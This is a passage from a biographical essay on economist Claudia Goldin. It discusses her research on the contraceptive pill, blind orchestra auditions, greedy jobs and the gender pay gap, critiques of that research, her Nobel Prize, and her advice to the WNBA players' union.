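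The federal government approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960, and married women took it up quickly. But until the late 1960s no state let doctors prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and in most states people were minors until 21. At different times, states then lowered the age of majority or gave minors more rights. California and Georgia were the first to let minors obtain birth control without parental consent, in 1968, followed by Mississippi in 1969 and Arkansas in 1970. Goldin and Katz thought such a mixed group of states was unlikely to reflect the strength of the women's movement, so they treated the timing of the changes as more or less accidental.

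This allowed them to use difference-in-differences. If early marriage fell by 6 percentage points in a state that changed its law and by 4 points over the same years in a state that did not, they would attribute the extra 2 points to the law. Their sample was about 60,000 college graduates born between 1935 and 1957, of whom 41 percent had married before 23. Access to the pill at 18 lowered that share by about 2 points, and access by 17 lowered it by about 3. These effects amount to 24 to 37 percent of the fall in early marriage from women born in the 1940s to those born in the early 1950s.

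Abortion complicated the analysis, since five states legalized it in 1970 and the Supreme Court did so nationally in 1973. Goldin and Katz accounted for it in several ways, with different results. When they included each state's abortion rate, the pill's effect shrank to about 1 point and was no longer statistically significant. When they also allowed for a separate long-run trend in each state, the pill's effect returned to 2 points and abortion's effect disappeared.

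The evidence on careers was less direct because Goldin and Katz compared women born in different years across the whole country instead of comparing states. They estimated that the pill could explain 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points of a 1.7-point rise in the share of college women working as lawyers or doctors between 1970 and 1990. Nearly any other change for women born around 1950, such as new laws against discrimination, could also have affected this comparison.

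Caitlin Myers, an economist at Middlebury College, challenged the paper in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?* (2012). She pointed out that researchers had classified the state laws inconsistently, and argued that they had not properly separated access to the pill from access to abortion, which young women gained at nearly the same time. She compiled a new record of the laws and ran the comparison again. In *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), she concluded that abortion had led to substantial changes in marriage and motherhood, whereas the pill had contributed to the sexual revolution but had not led to such changes. According to the extracts in Marginal Revolution's *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), legal and accessible abortion reduced first births before age 19 by 34 percent, first marriages by 19 percent, and marriages prompted by a pregnancy by 63 percent.

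Myers's results seriously weaken the claim about marriage, particularly since the original estimates were already sensitive to how Goldin and Katz measured abortion. However, her main figures are for teenagers and don't settle the effect on careers. In its review of the evidence, *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, the Institute for Women's Policy Research accepted that abortion mattered more for teenage births. But it also argued that a young woman who knows she will be able to control when she has children may plan a more ambitious career, even if she ends up having them at the same age as she otherwise would have.

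A later test gives this some support. In *Legal Access to Reproductive Control Technology, Women's Education, and Earnings Approaching Retirement*, Lindo, Pineda-Torres and colleagues analyzed a survey of older Americans using both an earlier classification of the laws and Myers's. Being able to consent to the pill from 18 to 20 was associated with 0.37 more years of education under the earlier classification and 0.20 more under hers. The first estimate was marginally significant and the second was not significant. The employment result was more robust. Under both classifications, women with early access were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to have a job covered by Social Security in their late twenties. The researchers found no gain in women's hourly wages in their fifties.

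Years after Myers's article, Goldin still wrote in her autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation that the laws had changed "in somewhat random ways" and that this had let her and Katz identify the pill's effect on marriage and professional training.

### Blind auditions

In 1991 Goldin learned that orchestras were holding auditions with a screen between the musician and the jury. She discussed it in the kitchen of the NBER office with Cecilia Rouse, then a Harvard graduate student and later chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. They could get lists of orchestra members, but to measure the effect of the screen they also needed to know who had auditioned and failed. For a year no leading orchestra answered their calls and faxes. Then the New York Philharmonic let them into its archive, and most of the top eleven orchestras eventually followed. Some kept their records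 in attics and trailers. The project took almost a decade.

The results appeared in 2000 as *Orchestrating Impartiality*. Orchestras had adopted screens at different times and often used them in only some rounds, so Goldin and Rouse could compare how the same musician did with and without one. Women did worse on average in blind rounds than in open ones, perhaps because the screens had encouraged weaker candidates to audition. But when Goldin and Rouse followed individual musicians, they estimated that a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing by 50 percent in certain preliminary rounds and lowered it in semifinals.

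The paper became one of Goldin's most cited, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg referred to it in speeches and in a dissent. Its critics included the statistician Andrew Gelman, who argued in 2019 that the estimates were too imprecise to support the claims people made from them. In a hypothetical case where a screen appears to raise women's success rate by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 4, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 13.

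Goldin and Rouse had acknowledged in the paper's summary that some of their estimates had large standard errors and that one effect persistently ran in the opposite direction. They thought the weight of the evidence still favored the screens. Their reading of the records is defensible, but people who quote the 50 percent figure usually leave out these cautions.

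## The AEA presidency, the Nobel Prize and after, 2013–2026

Goldin was president of the American Economic Association (AEA), the main professional body of US economists, in 2013. She gave her presidential address in Philadelphia in January 2014, on the remaining gender earnings gap. By then women led men in education and made up about half of law and medical students. Yet in 2010 the median woman in a full-time, year-round job earned 77 cents for every dollar the median man earned. The figure had risen from 56 cents in 1980 to 74 cents in 2000 and then barely moved.

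In *A Grand Gender Convergence* (2014), her published AEA presidential address, Goldin argued that most of the remaining gender pay gap came from how employers pay for time. The gap would shrink considerably, and might vanish, if firms had no reason to pay disproportionately more to people who work long or particular hours.

### Gaps within occupations

Goldin found that most of the pay gap between male and female college graduates in full-time work arose within occupations, although many people had assumed that women earned less because they worked in lower-paying ones. Using Census Bureau surveys from 2009 to 2011, which distinguish 469 occupations, she calculated that paying women as much as men in the same occupation would close 58 to 68 percent of the gap, depending on the weights. Spreading women across occupations as men are would close the rest.

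The gap also varied widely between occupations. Female graduates in business occupations earned about 20 percent less than men of the same age and education who worked the same hours. In technology and science the difference was about 10 percent. The gap grew with age. In recent generations of graduates, women started at around 90 percent of men's pay, but the ratio soon fell, in some generations to below 70 percent, before recovering somewhat when the women were in their forties.

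To find out what the unequal occupations had in common, Goldin used a Department of Labor database that scores occupations on hundreds of characteristics. She picked five that seemed to make a worker hard to replace for an afternoon, including strict deadlines, frequent contact with other people and freedom to make decisions. Occupations that scored higher on these had larger gaps, as she expected, but the scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap between occupations.

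### Pay that rises faster than hours

In the address, Goldin called this kind of pay "nonlinear," and she later called the jobs "greedy." She reasoned that if only one lawyer knows a client's case, the firm loses something whenever she is unavailable, so it will pay a premium to someone who is always there. When a colleague can take over at no cost, one person's hour is worth as much as another's, and pay rises in proportion to hours.

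To see how this affects a couple, suppose both are lawyers who can choose between a job at a large firm and a flexible job. The firm values its lawyers at $100 an hour if they work at least 50 hours a week, but at $50 if they work fewer. The flexible job pays $60 an hour regardless of hours.

| | Large firm | Flexible job |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly pay for 60 hours | $6,000 | $3,600 |
| Weekly pay for 35 hours | $1,750 | $2,100 |

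A lawyer who wants to work 60 hours a week will choose the firm, and one who wants to work 35 will choose the flexible job. The second lawyer works 42 percent fewer hours than the first but earns 65 percent less.

Now suppose the couple have a child and can work 95 hours a week between them. If one works 60 hours at the firm and the other works 35 in the flexible job, they earn $8,100 a week. If they each work 47.5 hours, neither works enough to get the firm's higher rate, so both do better in flexible jobs and together they earn $5,700. Sharing the work equally costs them $2,400 a week, which they wouldn't lose if every job paid the same hourly rate.

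In economics, a compensating differential is the pay a worker gives up for a pleasant feature of a job. In Goldin's account, that feature is control over one's time, and the amount of pay given up depends on how the employer organizes the work. Employers can therefore reduce it by making workers better substitutes for one another.

### Business graduates and pharmacists

Goldin had tested much of this before the address. With Katz and the Chicago economist Marianne Bertrand, she surveyed about 2,500 people who earned MBAs at the University of Chicago between 1990 and 2006, and matched their answers to school records. Men and women started on similar pay, but after five years women earned about 74 cents for every dollar men earned, and after ten to sixteen years, 55 cents.

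Three differences accounted for 84 percent of the later gap. Courses and grades explained 24 percent, career breaks and experience 30 percent, and weekly hours another 30 percent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2023), which explained the Nobel committee's choice of Goldin, reports that by the tenth year women had taken an average of only about one year off in total, compared with about six weeks for men. But roughly two-thirds of the penalty for career breaks came from taking any time off at all.

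Children were the main reason for the differences in hours and breaks. In the year after a first birth, mothers who were still working cut their hours by 17 percent, and three or four years later the reduction had grown to 24 percent. Later births did not explain the increase. Goldin concluded that some mothers had tried to stay on the fast track and eventually found it unworkable. Mothers with high-earning husbands were the most likely to leave, probably because their families could afford it and because those husbands had little time to spend at home.

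Law showed the same pattern. Fifteen years after graduating from the University of Michigan's law school, lawyers who worked 10 percent more hours earned 12 to 14 percent more. Five years after graduation, longer hours brought no such premium.

Pharmacy used to resemble law more closely. Many pharmacists owned their shops, mixed drugs themselves and knew their customers, and women often worked as part-time assistants to male owners. The share of pharmacists employed by large chains and hospitals then rose from about 25 percent around 1970 to about 75 percent four decades later. Standardized drugs and shared computer records let any pharmacist serve any customer. Goldin and Katz found that hourly pay now hardly depended on hours worked, and that part-time work carried no penalty. Women in full-time pharmacy jobs earned 60 cents for every dollar men earned in 1970 and 85 cents in recent data,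 or 93 to 95 cents after adjusting for hours.

No law or campaign for family-friendly jobs seems to have caused this change, which makes it a useful example of what reorganizing work can do. It isn't a pure test, though, because owners had been disproportionately men, and some of men's earlier earnings advantage was profit from owning a shop. When chains replaced the owners, that advantage would have shrunk even if part-time work had remained costly.

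### Discrimination and norms

The couple in the example lose $2,400 by sharing equally, but they earn the same $8,100 whichever of them takes the flexible job. Greedy pay explains why they would divide the roles, but not why the woman usually takes the lower-paid one. Critics can reasonably answer that social norms lead couples to choose this, or that discrimination has already reduced what they would lose by interrupting her career. The MBA results do not rule out discrimination, since a woman may cut her hours because her firm has passed her over for promotion.

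Goldin thought that explanations based on differences in bargaining and competitiveness had some merit but left out too much. They do not explain why a career break costs far more in finance than in pharmacy, why the gap widens so much with age, or why women without children earn almost as much as comparable men. In her autobiographical essay, Goldin ranked bias and discrimination below the difficult choices that couples face in a labor market of greedy jobs. She remained interested in discrimination, and in the year of the address she published "A Pollution Theory of Discrimination," which she had first drafted in the 1990s, on why men might keep women out of an occupation even if they feel no hostility toward them.

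Her answer is stronger against the claim that employers simply pay women less for the same work than against the claim about norms. Norms about who looks after children would also produce a gap that appears with motherhood and grows with age. Pharmacists, her own example, are paid nearly in proportion to their hours, but the men still work about nine hours a week more than the women, and more than 40 percent of the mothers work part-time from their early thirties to about 50. Ending the premium for long hours can therefore nearly equalize hourly pay and still leave mothers with lower annual earnings. Goldin said in the address that men need not do more at home for the gap to close, "although that wouldn't hurt." Closing the gap in annual earnings, however, would probably require them to.

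Comparisons between countries also suggest that norms matter, since having children seems to reduce mothers' earnings more where attitudes to gender are more conservative. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites estimated losses of 21 to 26 percent in Denmark and Sweden, 31 to 44 percent in the United States and Britain, and 51 to 61 percent in Germany and Austria.

Later tests of the flexibility argument gave mixed results. In Norway, mothers lost more earnings in business and law, where pay rises faster than hours, than in science and medicine. In the United States, limits on weekly hours in some medical specialties drew more women into them and had no effect on men. But a study of Uber drivers, who set their own hours, gave less support to the idea that inflexibility causes the pay gap. The committee concluded that parenthood accounts for a substantial part of the remaining gap, and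 that economists still disagree about exactly how.

### "Career and Family"

Goldin placed this argument in a longer history in *Career and Family* (2021), which grew out of her Harvard course and its account of five generations of college-educated women. She distinguishes a career, which a person builds over many years and which becomes part of their identity, from a job, which they do mainly for the income.

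| Graduated | What many of them aimed for or achieved |
|---|---|
| 1900–1919 | A career or a family |
| 1920–1945 | A job, then a family |
| 1946–1965 | A family, then a job |
| 1966–1979 | A career, then a family |
| From 1980 | A career and a family |

Each generation could learn only partly from the previous one, because a student had to choose her education before she could see her mother's whole working life. In survey data that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences took from Goldin's earlier work, 35 percent of women aged 20 and 21 in 1967 expected to have a job at age 35. That was close to their mothers' employment rate of about 30 percent, but about 65 percent of them were working at that age. By 1979, 80 percent expected to work, slightly more than the 75 percent who later did.

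Goldin called this change in expectations the "quiet revolution." Women who expected long careers took more mathematics and science in high school and entered professional schools in much larger numbers. They then reached workplaces that still gave the largest rewards to people with someone else at home to care for the family, which is why the book ends by discussing greedy jobs.

### A trial for economics departments

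As AEA president, Goldin also turned her attention to the shortage of women in her own profession. Only about 30 percent of undergraduate economics majors were women. More women than men graduate from college, and in 2013 male graduates were 2.8 times as likely as female graduates to have majored in economics.

She obtained records from a highly ranked institution, which she disguised as "Adams College." Among incoming students, twice as many men as women planned to major in economics. The gap widened after the introductory course because women who got less than an A− often dropped the subject, while men continued almost regardless of their grade. Mathematical ability had little to do with the initial gap or its widening.

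In 2014 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded a randomized trial, the Undergraduate Women in Economics Challenge, which began the next year, after Goldin's presidency had ended. Avilova and Goldin (2023) described the design and results in *What Did UWE Do for Economics?* They ranked 88 willing colleges and universities, divided them into four groups of 22, and randomly chose five from each group for treatment. The other 68 served as controls. Each treated department got $12,500 and advice for one year, and chose its own mix of inexpensive measures. Some explained to new students that economics covers health, education and inequality as well as finance. Others started clubs, invited more female speakers or redesigned introductory courses.

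Using graduation data through 2021, Avilova and Goldin found that the program raised the share of women majoring in economics, relative to men, at liberal arts colleges. It had no effect at large universities overall, perhaps because small measures reached too few of their students. Universities that also ran their own experiments had moderate success.

The result for liberal arts colleges is encouraging but rests on a small comparison, since they made up only 20 of the 88 institutions. The result for universities that ran their own experiments is weaker evidence, because those departments chose to do the extra work, and more committed departments might have attracted more women anyway. Each school also combined measures in its own way, so the trial can't show which measures worked.

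After stepping down as director of the NBER's economic history program in 2017, Goldin became co-director of its Gender in the Economy group.

### The Nobel Prize

On October 9, 2023, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Goldin the economics prize "for having advanced our understanding of women's labor market outcomes." She was the third woman among 93 laureates in economics and the first to win alone, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Workplace gender gap study earns Claudia Goldin historic Nobel win* (2023). Elinor Ostrom in 2009 and Esther Duflo in 2019 had each shared the prize with men.

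The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited Goldin with establishing four sets of facts. Three came from the work behind her 1990 book: the U-shaped curve of women's employment, the return of married women to work, and the slow rise in women's relative pay alongside growing wage discrimination. The fourth, from her presidential address, was that most of today's gender pay gap is within occupations.

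The committee also praised her for explaining these changes with a single framework of supply and demand, in which families, employers and the customs of the time constrain women's choices. It concluded that even a successful policy may take a long time to show up in national averages.

The committee was more cautious about some of her individual papers than about her work as a whole. It pointed out that the blind-audition effects were significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than economists usually apply, and were hard to interpret in later rounds. But it called the evidence that the birth control pill had a transformative effect compelling, which is hard to reconcile with Myers's reanalysis.

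### Since the prize

Goldin released *Why Women Won* as a working paper in the month her Nobel Prize was announced. She compiled 155 important moments in American women's rights between 1905 and 2023 and found that 45 percent of them fell between 1963 and 1973. She attributed this concentration to the civil rights movement, which gave women's advocates an opening, and to women's growing employment and the belief that their votes mattered. Women then divided over further change, and many organized against it.

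In *The Downside of Fertility* (2025) she turned to falling birth rates. She argued that as women gain more control over their education, work and childbearing, they have more to lose if a partner leaves the child care to them. Birth rates therefore depend partly on whether men can convincingly promise to do their share.

Harvard named her a University Professor, its highest faculty rank, in 2025. In 2026 she received the Talcott Parsons Prize, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences gives for work in the social sciences.

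Goldin accepted three of the hundreds of requests she received after the Nobel, according to a news report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claudia Goldin and the WNBA* (2026). One of the three came in March 2024 from the players' union of the Women's National Basketball Association (WNBA), which was preparing to negotiate a new contract. She agreed on the condition that the union not pay her.

WNBA players then earned less than one cent for every dollar paid to players in the men's league, the NBA. The NBA owns about half of the WNBA and had negotiated a joint broadcasting deal worth $77 billion over 11 years. DeSmith reports in *A Nobel laureate's assist to women's basketball pros* that less than 3 percent of that money went to the women's league.

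Goldin worked out a fairer pay ratio from the size of the audiences. In 2024 an average WNBA game drew 77 percent of the television audience of an average NBA game. Because WNBA games are shorter and the NBA season has nearly twice as many games, she put the WNBA's total viewing at about 30 percent of the NBA's. Ticket sales gave a similar figure. The WNBA's total attendance was about a tenth of the NBA's, but it has far fewer teams and players, so its attendance per player was about a quarter of the NBA's. She concluded that WNBA players should earn roughly 25 to 30 cents for every dollar NBA players earn.

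This calculation assumes that a viewer or spectator is worth the same to both leagues, and that players in both should receive the same share of revenue. Advertisers and ticket buyers might pay more for one league than the other, but the existing ratio was so low that the players would have had a strong case even after a large correction.

The union and the league reached an agreement in March 2026. Average pay rose by nearly 400 percent to more than $580,000, and the players' share of revenue rose from 9.3 to 20 percent. Caitlin Clark's base salary, which was $76,535 when she was the top draft pick of 2024, is now around $520,000. That is still only about 4 percent of the $12 million that the NBA's top pick of 2023 received in his first year. CEPR, a Washington think tank, credits Goldin with strengthening the union's position but also attributes the contract to the union's bargaining strategy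 and the players' solidarity. The 2024 rookies had also given the players more bargaining power by bringing the league larger crowds and television audiences.
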